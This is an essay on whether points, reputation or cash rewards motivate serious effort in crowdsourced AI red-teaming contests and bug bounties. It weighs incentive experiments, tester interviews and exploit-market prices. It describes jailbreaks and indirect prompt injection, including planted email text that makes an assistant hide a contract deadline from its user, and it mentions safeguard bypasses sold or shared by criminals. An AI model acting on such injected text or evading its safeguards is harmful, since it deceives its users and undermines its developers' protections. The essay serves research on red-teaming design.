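# Can points and reputation motivate serious effort in crowdsourced AI red teaming?

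## What crowdsourced AI red teaming is and what it can offer testers

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its flaws. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for exercises that simulated the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted it. AI developers now red team their own models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, identifies three kinds of AI red team: hand-picked experts, crowds, and language models that attack automatically. Crowdsourced red teaming opens the work to many outsiders, who choose whether to take part and when to stop. The organiser can't tell them to spend another week on a model that is hard to break, as a developer could tell an employee, so it has to give them a reason to continue.

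### From sign-up to verdict

Most exercises follow four steps, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, which draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. Organisers gather people, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results so that developers can fix the system and test later ones.

A typical online event runs much like the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a month-long contest run in 2025 by Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Each tester registers a single account, reads a list of target behaviours (such as leaking a customer's private data) and picks one of several models whose names the organisers hide. The tester then types a message, reads the reply, adjusts the message and tries again. When a reply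 looks like a success, which contestants call a break, the tester submits the conversation. An automated judge returns a verdict immediately, and a tester who disagrees can appeal to a human expert. In this contest, the organisers added new target behaviours every week, banned automated tools and required testers to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended.

What counts as a break depends on the kind of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce something its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that does this across a whole set of forbidden questions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material read by an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools), hoping to hijack what the agent does. The US standards agency NIST also calls this agent hijacking. The user is the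 victim here, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose user asks it to check for urgent email. Text planted in a marketing message makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Two common formats are capture-the-flag contests and bug bounties. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers set tasks with a definite test of success, and each solved task earns points. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. One task was to make an AI film guide give away spoilers. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. *AI Safety Bounties*, a Rethink Priorities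 study written in 2023, explains that the company announces which systems are in scope, an outsider reports a flaw with the steps to reproduce it, and the company pays once its developers have confirmed the flaw.

Contests and bug bounties have begun to merge. According to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), Gray Swan ran a contest on indirect prompt injection in autumn 2026, with new scenarios each week and $300,000 in prizes. Reflection, one of the AI developers sponsoring the contest, called it a bug bounty in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

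### What organisers can offer

Rewards divide roughly into points and real stakes. Points are scores, ranks, badges or play money that can't be exchanged for cash. Real stakes are cash or paid work that a participant gains by succeeding, or money the participant can lose. With either, the tester usually bears the risk that many hours of work will earn nothing, though how much of that risk varies a good deal.

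Points and ranks are the cheapest rewards to offer. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly training contest, awards ten points for each break, ranks testers on a global leaderboard, and gives extra recognition to those who take part week after week. Testers earn no cash even if they succeed, and the organiser risks only the cost of running the site. The points are fairly safe for testers, because someone who breaks a model on Friday gets the same ten as someone who broke it on Wednesday.

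Public credit offers testers a little more, because other people may act on it. Gray Swan presents its testers' profiles as a record that employers can check. A tester working for this kind of credit risks finding nothing, or finding something and having no employer look at the profile.

Co-authorship of a research paper is a rarer form of credit. Microsoft began a contest on hijacking an email assistant in December 2024 and told entrants that winning teams might be invited to co-author the resulting paper. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) includes people who submitted prizewinning attacks among its authors. Microsoft did not offer co-authorship to teams that won no prize, although it kept the right to use their entries too.

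Access to models is the exception to the pattern, at least when testers get it before they start. An organiser who lets people use an unreleased model has rewarded them in advance, and so bears the risk that they find nothing. Some of the targets in the 2025 agent contest were unreleased at the time, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Rethink Priorities suggested giving more access to testers with a record of success, who might see a model's internal activity or retrain a copy of it. Testers bear the risk again when access is a prize, as when OpenAI asked the public for feedback on ChatGPT in 2022, received 1,500 entries and gave out 20 awards of $500 in credits for using its models.

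Later paid work can be worth far more to a tester than any of these rewards, but it takes the longest to arrive. The ten people with the most breaks in the 2025 contest were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. By June of that year, Gray Swan (2025) had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from among its participants. Testers bear the whole risk of unsuccessful work until they are hired. The employer then takes on that risk, since a salaried red teamer gets the same pay even in a month when they fail to break the model.

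When only the top few teams win cash, testers can get past a defence and still win nothing. Microsoft divided $10,000 among four teams, with $4,000 for the winner and $1,000 for fourth place. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted 292 teams in the main phase, so 288 of them won no money. Some of those teams had failed to get past the defences, but others may have got past many of them and lost to faster or more thorough teams.

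When a company pays per finding, a tester's pay doesn't depend on how much other testers find. OpenAI's bug bounty now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The tester still risks finding nothing, but the company risks having to pay for more findings than it budgeted for. With a fixed pool, testers bear that second risk too, because each finding is worth less as the total grows. For the first two weeks of its 2025 contest, Gray Swan split $15,000 equally across all breaks, and it gave the example that 3,000 breaks would make each one worth $5. It paid only testers whose total winnings reached $100, though smaller sums carried over to later contests. At $5 a break, a tester with no other prize would have needed 20 breaks to reach that minimum.

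Paying only the first person to find a result keeps the organiser from paying for it twice, but it is the harshest arrangement for testers. The same contest offered $300 to the first person to break a given model on all of that week's target behaviours. Someone who did the same an hour later got nothing from that bounty, and the chance of this happening grows with every rival who joins.

### What a reward may change

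Saying that a reward "increases effort" can mean that it changes how many people take part, how skilled they are, how long they work, or which flaws they look for.

The number of people is the easiest thing to observe. Rethink Priorities estimated that traditional bug bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money. The 2025 agent contest offered $171,800 in prizes and had almost 2,000 participants, or about $86 per participant. Microsoft's contest offered $10,000 and registered 621 people in its main phase, or about $16 per person. Total prize money is therefore a poor guide to how many people take part, and these ratios can't be used to estimate how many more people an extra dollar would attract.

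Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the company's online community of about 15,000 had not shrunk, but that fewer people were now both able and willing to attack the leading models. He said this was because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did. It is also not easy to tell in advance who will be skilled. The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

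How long people work matters because some flaws are found only after many attempts. In Microsoft's contest, teams that eventually beat a classifier trained to spot injections needed an average of 89 tries before their first success. Those that beat a second language model acting as judge needed an average of 506. The number of tries varied very widely in both cases, but on those averages, a team that stopped after 200 would have beaten the classifier and not the judge. Serious effort here means skilled work sustained long enough to find flaws that a casual attempt would miss.

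Testers also choose which flaws to look for. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds under time pressure typically went for harms that were easy to produce, so risks that took more work to expose could remain completely untested. A tester who earns the same for every break has the same reason to pick the easy ones. Organisers can counter this by paying for something specific. In 2025, Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for cases where a model refused a harmless request, a fault that few attackers would bother to look for. For *DEF CON 33*, its small event at a hacker conference, it proposed separate $250 prizes for the most elegant, most persuasive, wildest and shortest attacks.

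A single reward can strongly affect one of the four and barely affect the others. For example, the 2025 contest paid $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to score a break, which gave them a reason to join but not to stay and try for a second break.

### Hours, attempts and findings

Effort is hard to measure. Hours come closest to the ordinary meaning of the word, since testers give up their time. But the organiser of an online contest can see at most how long a tester spends on the site, not the time they spend thinking about the problem elsewhere.

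The number of attempts in a red-teaming contest is hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues reported on a three-week contest in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with the target models, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That averages 585 chats and 19 successes per person, although a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the totals. An event's rules also affect the count. Microsoft let teams submit entries automatically, up to one a minute, with no penalty for failure. It collected 461,640 submissions over two phases, of which only 208,095 were distinct. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, a higher success rate could raise a contestant's ranking, which gave contestants some reason to make fewer attempts.

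Counting reports is even worse, because a language model can now write one in seconds. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Invalid reports are worthless, and even valid ones can repeat one another. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, one participant contributed 63 successful attacks with nearly identical wording, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A leaderboard that scores every pairing of model and target behaviour would credit that person many times, though a developer trying to fix the weakness would learn little more from all 63 attacks than from one.

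Organisers want valid, novel findings, but the number of findings is also a flawed measure of effort because it depends on the target as much as on the tester. In that same contest, 8.5% of attempts on the weakest model succeeded, against 0.5% on the strongest, so the same number of attempts produced 17 times as many breaks on the weakest model. A skilled person can work for weeks on a strong model and find nothing. If nobody achieves the break the organisers asked for, known as a clean result, the count is zero whether hundreds of people tried hard or a few gave up on the first afternoon.

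### Three views of what testers need

On one view, skilled people will put serious effort into breaking a model for points, reputation and the interest of the problem, and offering cash adds little to what they find.

Others counter that points can attract many casual players, but that the people able to break a well-defended model will not spend weeks on it unless they are paid for succeeding.

Another view is that what testers find at an event depends more on whom the organisers recruit and what they count as a success than on whether the reward is points or money.

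## The case that points and reputation are enough

Supporters of this view need to believe only that enough skilled people will attack AI models without pay. Their case starts with motive. These people get an absorbing puzzle, standing among others who know how hard it was, a sense of having made AI safer, and a public record that may lead to a job. Supporters also argue that a small cash reward may do harm, because someone who was enjoying a puzzle starts to ask whether the pay is worth the trouble. They can also cite the accuracy of some play-money prediction markets, bug hunters' weak response to higher pay, and the findings of unpaid platforms.

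### What people who attack language models say

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who worked in inventory at a cannabis farm.

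Most of the 28 people interviewed did red teaming in their own time, mainly out of curiosity or enjoyment. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses in public. When the interviewers asked about outside rewards, many mentioned social credit, such as the attention a funny or surprising result gets on social media. Some had a professional motive, either because they already worked on a red team or because they hoped to stay employable. The same person can have several of these motives. A participant who had dropped out of community college described getting lost in trial and error for an hour or two without planning to, and also said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

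The interviews also suggest an advantage of working without prizes. Participants borrowed and improved one another's prompts, and were careful to credit whoever had the idea first. Even members of professional red teams built their toolkits from what hobbyists posted on Twitter. A cash contest gives people a reason to keep a good method to themselves, at least until they are paid.

It is less clear whether this amounts to serious effort. Apart from the professionals, most participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they meant to write about it. That was often sufficient against the models of early 2023, but it seems short compared with Microsoft's later email contest, where teams that beat the toughest single defence described above needed 506 tries on average. Interviewees said much of the fun came from strange and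 unexpected replies, and a model that refuses several hundred times in a row is less fun to attack.

Some people enjoy the challenge of a model that refuses them. The best-known jailbreaker, who goes by Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator, published a working jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after its launch in May 2024. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he told VentureBeat in *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). He said each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over a company's resources and researchers. He also earned money from contract work, including red teaming. He later sat out a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic, according to the programme notes for Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI*. He complained of faults in the contest's interface and judging, and wanted the resulting data made public.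 The 28-member hacker group he helps lead has turned down corporate work on similar grounds. For these people, money did not make up for conditions they disliked. But few potential testers already have a reputation and an income, as Pliny did.

Fun is less dominant among ordinary users. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed roughly 900 people. About 13% had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 14% to explore its limits and 13% to get specific information that it would not give them, and some gave more than one reason. The third group wanted the answer, so they had no reason to continue once they had it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build test sets for a living. They gave different reasons, ranging from observing real jailbreaks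 to filling technical or regulatory gaps.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from people who look for flaws in ordinary software. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 56 bug hunters to list what influenced them, then had another 159 rate the 54 factors that emerged. They estimated a weight for each factor by comparing which of two factors each hunter rated higher, rather than by averaging the ratings, because the step from "very" to "extremely" important may not equal the step below it. If one factor's weight is *a* and another's is *b*, the chance that a hunter prefers the first is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a hunter has a two-in-three chance of preferring a factor with twice the weight of another.

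The hunters considered money the most important benefit, with learning also near the top and reputation among the least important. This weakens the claims about standing more than the claims about interest, because they did value what they learned. People may understate how much they care about status, but anyone who argues that a leaderboard can replace cash still has to explain why people who already had both put reputation so low.

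### When a small payment does harm

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that a reward can crowd out the motive a person already had. In an early experiment, Edward Deci had students play with a puzzle in three sessions and paid one group for solving it in the second session only. In the third session, that group spent less time on the puzzle than students who were never paid. One explanation is that people infer their motives partly from their circumstances, so someone who was paid to solve a puzzle concludes that they did it for the money and loses interest when the pay stops.

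Deci measured interest after the reward had ended. For a contest organiser, the more immediate question is whether people work less while the reward is on offer. Gneezy and Rustichini tested this in two experiments in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000).

In the first experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. Every student received 60 Israeli shekels (NIS) for attending. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other three got 0.1, 1 or 3 NIS per correct answer. The second experiment followed 90 pairs of schoolchildren collecting door to door for charity. The organisers told every pair that they would publish how much each had collected. A third of the pairs got no pay, a third were promised 1% of what they raised, and a third 10%.

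| Task | Payment | Average result | Average of the ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test (correct answers) | None | 28.4 | 43.0 |
| | 0.1 NIS per answer | 23.1 | 40.1 |
| | 1 NIS per answer | 34.7 | 45.5 |
| | 3 NIS per answer | 34.1 | 45.0 |
| Charity collection (NIS per pair) | None | 239 | 439 |
| | 1% | 154 | 316 |
| | 10% | 219 | 408 |

In both experiments, people did worse for a small payment than for none. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that merely offering money changes what people think the arrangement is about. On their account, the unpaid students saw themselves as helping with a study and the unpaid children saw themselves as helping a charity, while those offered a small payment saw a badly paid job. Few people seem to expect this effect. Of 53 other students who would earn money from a test-taker's correct answers, 46 chose to give up a tenth of it as an incentive. An organiser who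 adds a few dollars per finding to a volunteer event may be making the same mistake.

The drop is less certain than its fame suggests. If the small payment had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap this large about one time in ten in each experiment (p = 0.09 for the test and 0.10 for the collection). Much of the gap in the test came from students who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the lowest rate got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 who received no payment per answer. Among the rest, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop in the charity collection is harder to dismiss, because the ten best pairs in the 1% group raised far less than the ten best unpaid pairs (p = 0.003).

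The test also counts against the view that points are enough. Students paid 1 NIS per answer got about 22% more right than students paid nothing per answer. Here too, most of the difference came from people who barely tried when there was nothing to earn. But the charity collection is a closer parallel to red teaming, because the children had a good cause and knew that others would see their results. Children offered a 10% commission raised no more than children offered none.

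At the lowest rate, a perfect score would have added 5 NIS, or about 8%, to the 60 NIS that every student received anyway. At 1 NIS per answer, it would have added 83%. Whether testers would see Gray Swan's example of $5 per break as an insult or a pleasant extra presumably depends on how long a break takes. It is also unclear how crowding out applies to a prize pool. The students knew what each answer would earn them, whereas someone entering a $10,000 contest sees a large sum and a small chance of winning it.

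### Awards that carry no money

If small payments are risky, an organiser might give recognition alone. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested this on the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing many of its new volunteer editors. Every month for 11 months, she screened out vandals, advertisers and people who had made only one edit, then chose 150 of the remaining newcomers at random. Each received a small picture of an edelweiss on their discussion page, and their username appeared on a public list of winners. The other newcomers who passed the screening were not contacted and served as a comparison group.

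Of the 1,617 award winners, 42% were active again in the following month, compared with 35% of the 2,390 others. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that size. When only edits to articles were counted, the figures were 36% and 32%. Winners were also more likely to make 100 or more edits in the month, so the award did more than prompt a quick thank-you visit. A difference between the groups lasted through the following year, though Gallus thought early success had probably led to further success. Some winners also later received higher awards.

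The editors used pseudonyms and the award had no cash value, so few can have stayed because they expected it to help their careers. Gallus suggested that the award made newcomers feel they belonged, and that newcomers may also have valued the status. Either motive would help a red-teaming community that wants people to come back next month.

However, the edelweiss award on Wikipedia was a surprise, so editors who didn't receive it didn't know they had missed out. A leaderboard's rewards are known in advance, and almost everyone can see that they are not at the top. That may motivate someone in third place but discourage someone in three-hundredth. Gallus decided against handing out the higher Wikipedia awards at random because earlier winners who had worked for one and failed to get it might have lost motivation. Returning to edit an encyclopedia also takes much less effort than spending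 weeks on failed attempts to break a model.

### Reputation as a deferred payment

Some testers have gone from winning contests to full-time jobs. Joey Melo won a prompt injection contest run by the security company Pangea in March 2025, against more than 1,000 entrants, and Pangea then hired him to attack AI models full time, according to IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025). The contest also had a $10,000 prize fund, according to Pangea's *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory in Pangea's $10,000 AI Prompt Injection Challenge*, so reputation was not the only reward. Valen Tagliabue, who has a background in psychology, won the first HackAPrompt, a public jailbreaking contest, and later a contest held by Anthropic. He now works full time as a red teamer. HackAPrompt's *Hack AI. Win Money* puts his prize money at more than $28,000 and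 tells his story under an invitation to start a career in the field.

HackAPrompt 2.0, held in 2025, came close to putting this first view into practice. The organiser offered $50,000 for a track on chemical, biological, nuclear and similar dangers and $60,000 for one on agents, according to Learn Prompting's *NEW: HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*. Another track, run with Pliny and named after him, instead offered open data, a leaderboard and the possibility of recruitment. HackAPrompt has since released every submission to that track.

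Each part of that offer suits a different motive. Open data appeals to people who, like Pliny, think knowledge of how models fail should belong to everyone, and it also gives contestants a permanent record of their work that others can check. The leaderboard offers standing. Recruitment offers paid work, so contestants have a financial stake even if the contest itself pays nothing. A strong turnout for the Pliny track therefore couldn't show that points are enough. It would also be hard to separate the effect of these rewards from that of Pliny's fame, since most organisers can't offer the chance to impress a famous jailbreaker.

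A rough calculation shows how much a reputation could be worth in later pay. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass*, a course sales page, advertises a median salary of nearly $178,000 for AI red teamers. A company selling training has reason to pick a high figure, so suppose instead that a red-teaming job pays $50,000 a year more than the tester earns now. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest offered fast-tracked interviews to ten of almost 2,000 participants. If every interview led to such a job, the average entrant's chance of about one in 200 would be worth $250 for each year in the job. For a very good tester with a one-in-four chance, it would be worth $12,500 a year, far more than most contestants win in cash.

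Reputation is a powerful reward for skilled outsiders, such as a good jailbreaker who works at a cannabis farm, because it can lead to a better-paid job as a red teamer. It matters much less to a security engineer who already earns as much as a red teamer. That engineer is motivated only by interest in the puzzle, status and belief in the cause. Reputation also leads to jobs only while employers are hiring and believe that a high rank reflects skill.

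Deferred pay can't explain all of this effort, though. The Wikipedia editors responded to an award that no employer would see, and many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed simply liked the attention. Whether people work for recognition or for future pay may not matter much to the organiser, since a future employer bears the cost, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to get the same result with badges and no prospect of a job.

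### The people who never came

Interviews with volunteers have a more basic weakness, which is that they leave out people who would take part only if paid. Suppose that 1,000 people have the skill to break a well-defended model, that 50 enjoy it enough to do it unpaid, and that the other 950 would want money. Researchers who interviewed the active volunteers would hear about fun and curiosity, however many interviews they did. Asking volunteers to suggest others makes this worse, because they mostly know people like themselves. Inie and colleagues stopped at 28 interviews partly because new ones were adding little, but that shows only that they had heard the range of motives within one small community. Their aim was to describe the activity, not to estimate how many people would do it at a given price.

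The study of bug hunters has the same problem in the opposite direction. Akgul and colleagues recruited mostly by contacting people who had recently filed public reports on the two largest bounty platforms, and people who choose platforms that pay will tend to rate money highly. Both studies can be accurate about the people they reached, but neither shows what a skilled person who joined no event would have done under a different reward.

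A supporter of points can reply that 50 people may be plenty, because a developer needs only enough capable attackers to find the flaws before someone malicious does. This is a fair answer if the 50 look where the other 950 would, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. In the survey of chatbot users, women made up 42% of the whole sample but only 26% of the jailbreakers, and the interview study recorded just three of its 28 participants as female or not male. People who work for fun also choose targets that amuse them. Interview participants described games such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. Several of them doubted that the outputs that attract the most attention are the most harmful.

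Random assignment is the usual way to remove this kind of bias, but the experiments on payments and awards randomised people who had already chosen to take part. Gneezy and Rustichini's students had turned up for 60 NIS, and Gallus's editors had begun to edit, so neither experiment could show who stays away when there is no money. An organiser could find out by listing people with a record of difficult security work and inviting half of them, chosen at random, to a contest with cash prizes and the other half to the same contest with points instead. The comparison would have to include everyone invited, counting anyone who never replied as having found nothing.

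## The case that real stakes are required

Supporters of real stakes worry most about the people who skip unpaid contests. Someone able to break a well-defended model can usually find well-paid security work. A hard target may take them a full working week with little chance of success, and a successful attack is something they could keep, publish or sell. On this view, points may attract many participants, but they don't make up for the lost pay, the risk or the other offers.

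### When carrying on is worthwhile

A simple condition captures the argument. A tester will put *h* hours into an attack if

*p*(*V* + *B*) + *e*·*h* ≥ *w*·*h*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the prize, *B* is the value of the reputation from winning, *e* is the value of the enjoyment from an hour of the work, and *w* is what the tester could earn in an hour elsewhere. The left side is the tester's expected return from the attack, and the right side is what the same hours would earn in other work.

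These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a tester who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere thinks 40 hours of work would give them a 2% chance of winning $20,000. On average the prize is worth $400, or $10 an hour, while 40 hours of other work would pay $4,000. If the tester doesn't enjoy the attack, *V* + *B* must reach $200,000 for the attack to be worth the time. If they enjoy it enough to value each hour at $60, the prize and reputation only have to make up the other $40 an hour, so *V* + *B* only has to reach $80,000.

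Rearranging the condition shows why hard targets are so expensive:

*V* + *B* ≥ (*w* − *e*) × *h*/*p*

The last term, *h*/*p*, is the average number of hours the tester would spend per success over many such attacks. In the example it is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, so the reward for winning has to make up for a year's pay, minus the value of the enjoyment. If the same person has an even chance of breaking a weak model in two hours, *h*/*p* is four hours.

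| Illustrative case | *p* | *h* | *w* | *e* | *V* + *B* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target, no enjoyment | 2% | 40 | $100 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Hard target, some enjoyment | 2% | 40 | $100 | $60 | $80,000 |
| Hard target, student who enjoys it | 2% | 40 | $25 | $20 | $10,000 |
| Weak target, no enjoyment | 50% | 2 | $100 | $0 | $400 |

The student is a bargain only if their chance is 2%, the same as the professional's. If it is 0.1%, the figure rises to $200,000 again.

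The condition doesn't account for risk. A tester who spent 50 separate weeks on attacks like this one would still have a 36% chance of winning nothing all year, so anyone who needed the income to pay rent would want more than the condition requires.

Testers can also reconsider every evening whether to continue a 40-hour attack, and the hours they have already spent are no reason to go on. After 20 hours of refusals, a tester has reason to think that *p* is lower than they first believed, and is probably enjoying the work less. Someone can therefore start an attack happily for points and sensibly give up long before the 506 attempts that it took, on average, to beat Microsoft's hardest single defence.

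An organiser could instead pay for the tester's time. A $4,000 grant would cover the 40 hours whether or not the tester found anything, and would cost the organiser the same on average as a 2% chance of paying $200,000. The organiser would then bear the risk that the tester finds nothing, and would have to judge whether the tester really tried.

### What the best bug hunters earned

Bug bounty earnings offer some evidence of how well searching for flaws pays. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* reviews *Fixing a Hole*, a study by Ellis, Huang and colleagues of 61 bounty programmes on the HackerOne platform and one at Facebook. The top 1% of Facebook's hunters, seven people, each found a little under one bug a month and averaged $34,255 a year. The top six on HackerOne averaged $16,544. Trail of Bits pointed out that pest control workers in Mississippi earned slightly more than Facebook's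 best hunters. As a security consultancy, Trail of Bits has an interest in persuading companies to hire consultants, but the figures come from the platforms' own records.

Averages like these would not tempt many skilled engineers to leave a job. A few people have since earned far more. Rethink Priorities cites HackerOne's 2022 statement that 22 hackers had each earned more than $1 million in total. The same study repeats a hypothesis from earlier bounty research that the most successful independent hunters go on to take full-time jobs. If so, bounty programmes keep losing the people whose work they most need.

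The low earnings can also support the opposite view, because these hunters still found the most bugs. Trail of Bits suspected that many were professionals who did bounty hunting as a side job, knew a few kinds of bug very well, and used automated scanners to catch them when a new programme opened. If so, their hourly pay might have been excellent. The records don't include hours, so they can't show whether the best hunters were badly paid or just quick.

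### Keeping, publishing or selling a break

A tester who finds an exploit, meaning a working method of using a flaw, can report it and collect the prize, but they can also keep it, publish it, or sell it to someone who wants the flaw left open. A prize large enough to make the search worthwhile may still be too small to persuade the tester to report the exploit. A rival buyer can increase the effort people put into searching while reducing the number of flaws they report.

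Ordinary software has a well-established market of this kind, in which brokers buy exploits and resell them to governments and private organisations, usually without telling the software's maker. In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million for a set of exploits that takes over an iPhone or Android phone, according to SecurityWeek. Another broker, Crowdfense, offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that needs no action from the owner, ForkLog reported, while Google paid about $17 million in bounties for all its products in 2025. Apple doubled its top award that year to $2 million, before bonuses, for attacks comparable to those of commercial spyware, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

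Those are offers, and actual sale prices tend to be much lower. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, estimates that brokers pay 30% to 70% of the maximum they advertise. In the sales it lists, an Italian spyware company paid $45,000 for an Adobe Flash exploit in 2013, and the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way into a locked iPhone. Prices also depend on the buyer. The security researcher Charlie Miller turned down $10,000 from one US agency for a flaw in Linux and got $50,000 from another.

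In one of the best-documented recent sales, Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) puts the sales at up to $4 million, or at most $500,000 per component on average. The court sent him to prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. On the day of his sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, which MeriTalk reported had acquired at least eight tools made exclusively for the US government and its allies. The case confirms that exploits fetch large sums, but it can't show how often people who find flaws independently take them to a broker rather than to the software's maker.

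Jailbreaks appear to earn testers far less than some other model flaws. Mozilla runs a bounty programme called 0DIN that pays for flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its learned parameters. 0DIN tries to notify the developer, so it isn't a rival in the way that an exploit broker is, but it does give testers a buyer for jailbreaks that OpenAI excludes from its standing safety bounty.

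Criminals want jailbreaks too. ZeroFox's June 2026 *Flash Report* describes a forum user who said that Telegram channels were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply, and a seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but named no price. A third person posted, for free, what he said was a complete jailbreak of a model released the day before. It is hard to know whether any of these worked. Some criminals make money by renting out access to a jailbroken model. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes one service that charges up to $99 a month.

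Jailbreaks sell for less than phone exploits partly because a jailbreak is often a piece of text that any buyer can copy and pass on. The developer can also block an attack for every user at once because it runs the model on its own servers, whereas a phone exploit keeps working on every phone whose owner hasn't installed the update. The threat of a rival buyer is therefore weak for an ordinary jailbreak. It is probably stronger for an attack that hijacks agents with access to company data or money, although evidence of what such attacks sell for is lacking.

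The price of a jailbreak may also be a poor guide to the damage it can do. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the order to be a response to a method of bypassing safeguards, and that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Amazon reportedly told the government about the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody is known to have sold it, but a finding that could take a developer's best models off the market is worth much more to that developer than $1,000.

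For most testers, publishing or keeping a jailbreak is a more realistic alternative than selling it. Publishing brings attention the same day, as it did when Pliny released a jailbreak within hours of GPT-4o's launch. Bounty programs usually make testers wait. 0DIN requires researchers to keep a submission confidential for two weeks while it checks the flaw, and those who then sign a contract must stay quiet until the agreed disclosure date. A tester might also keep a technique that works on many models to use in the next contest, since a developer who learns of it can train the next model to resist it. In both cases, the prize has to make up for what the tester gives up by reporting.

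Some hackers don't sell to the highest bidder. In HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* (2015), Katie Moussouris, then the company's policy chief, wrote that even hackers who sell to governments often choose a side and refuse higher offers from the other. Trail of Bits found no evidence that researchers compare brokers' offers with bounties to get the best price, and considered the decision mostly a moral one. Moussouris also argued that software makers could not win a bidding war, because if they routinely paid six figures per bug, their own developers and testers would leave to hunt bugs and nobody would be left to fix them. Her argument applies less to a rare prize for breaking one very well-defended model, because few employees could expect to live on it.

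### More entrants, less effort from each

A big public prize attracts rivals. If only the best or fastest entry wins, each new rival reduces everyone else's chance, so *p* in the condition is the chance of both succeeding and beating the others. Ten equally good entrants competing for $20,000 would each win $2,000 on average. With 100 entrants, the average falls to $200, and many will decide that isn't worth a week of work.

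The organiser may still gain from a larger crowd, because it needs only one person to find the flaw. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) models both the drop in individual effort and the benefit of having more people search. Suppose each of ten entrants has an independent 2% chance of finding a flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If 100 people enter and lower effort halves each person's chance to 1%, the chance that somebody finds the flaw rises to 63%. Individual chances would have to fall to about 0.2% before the crowd of 100 did no better than the original ten.

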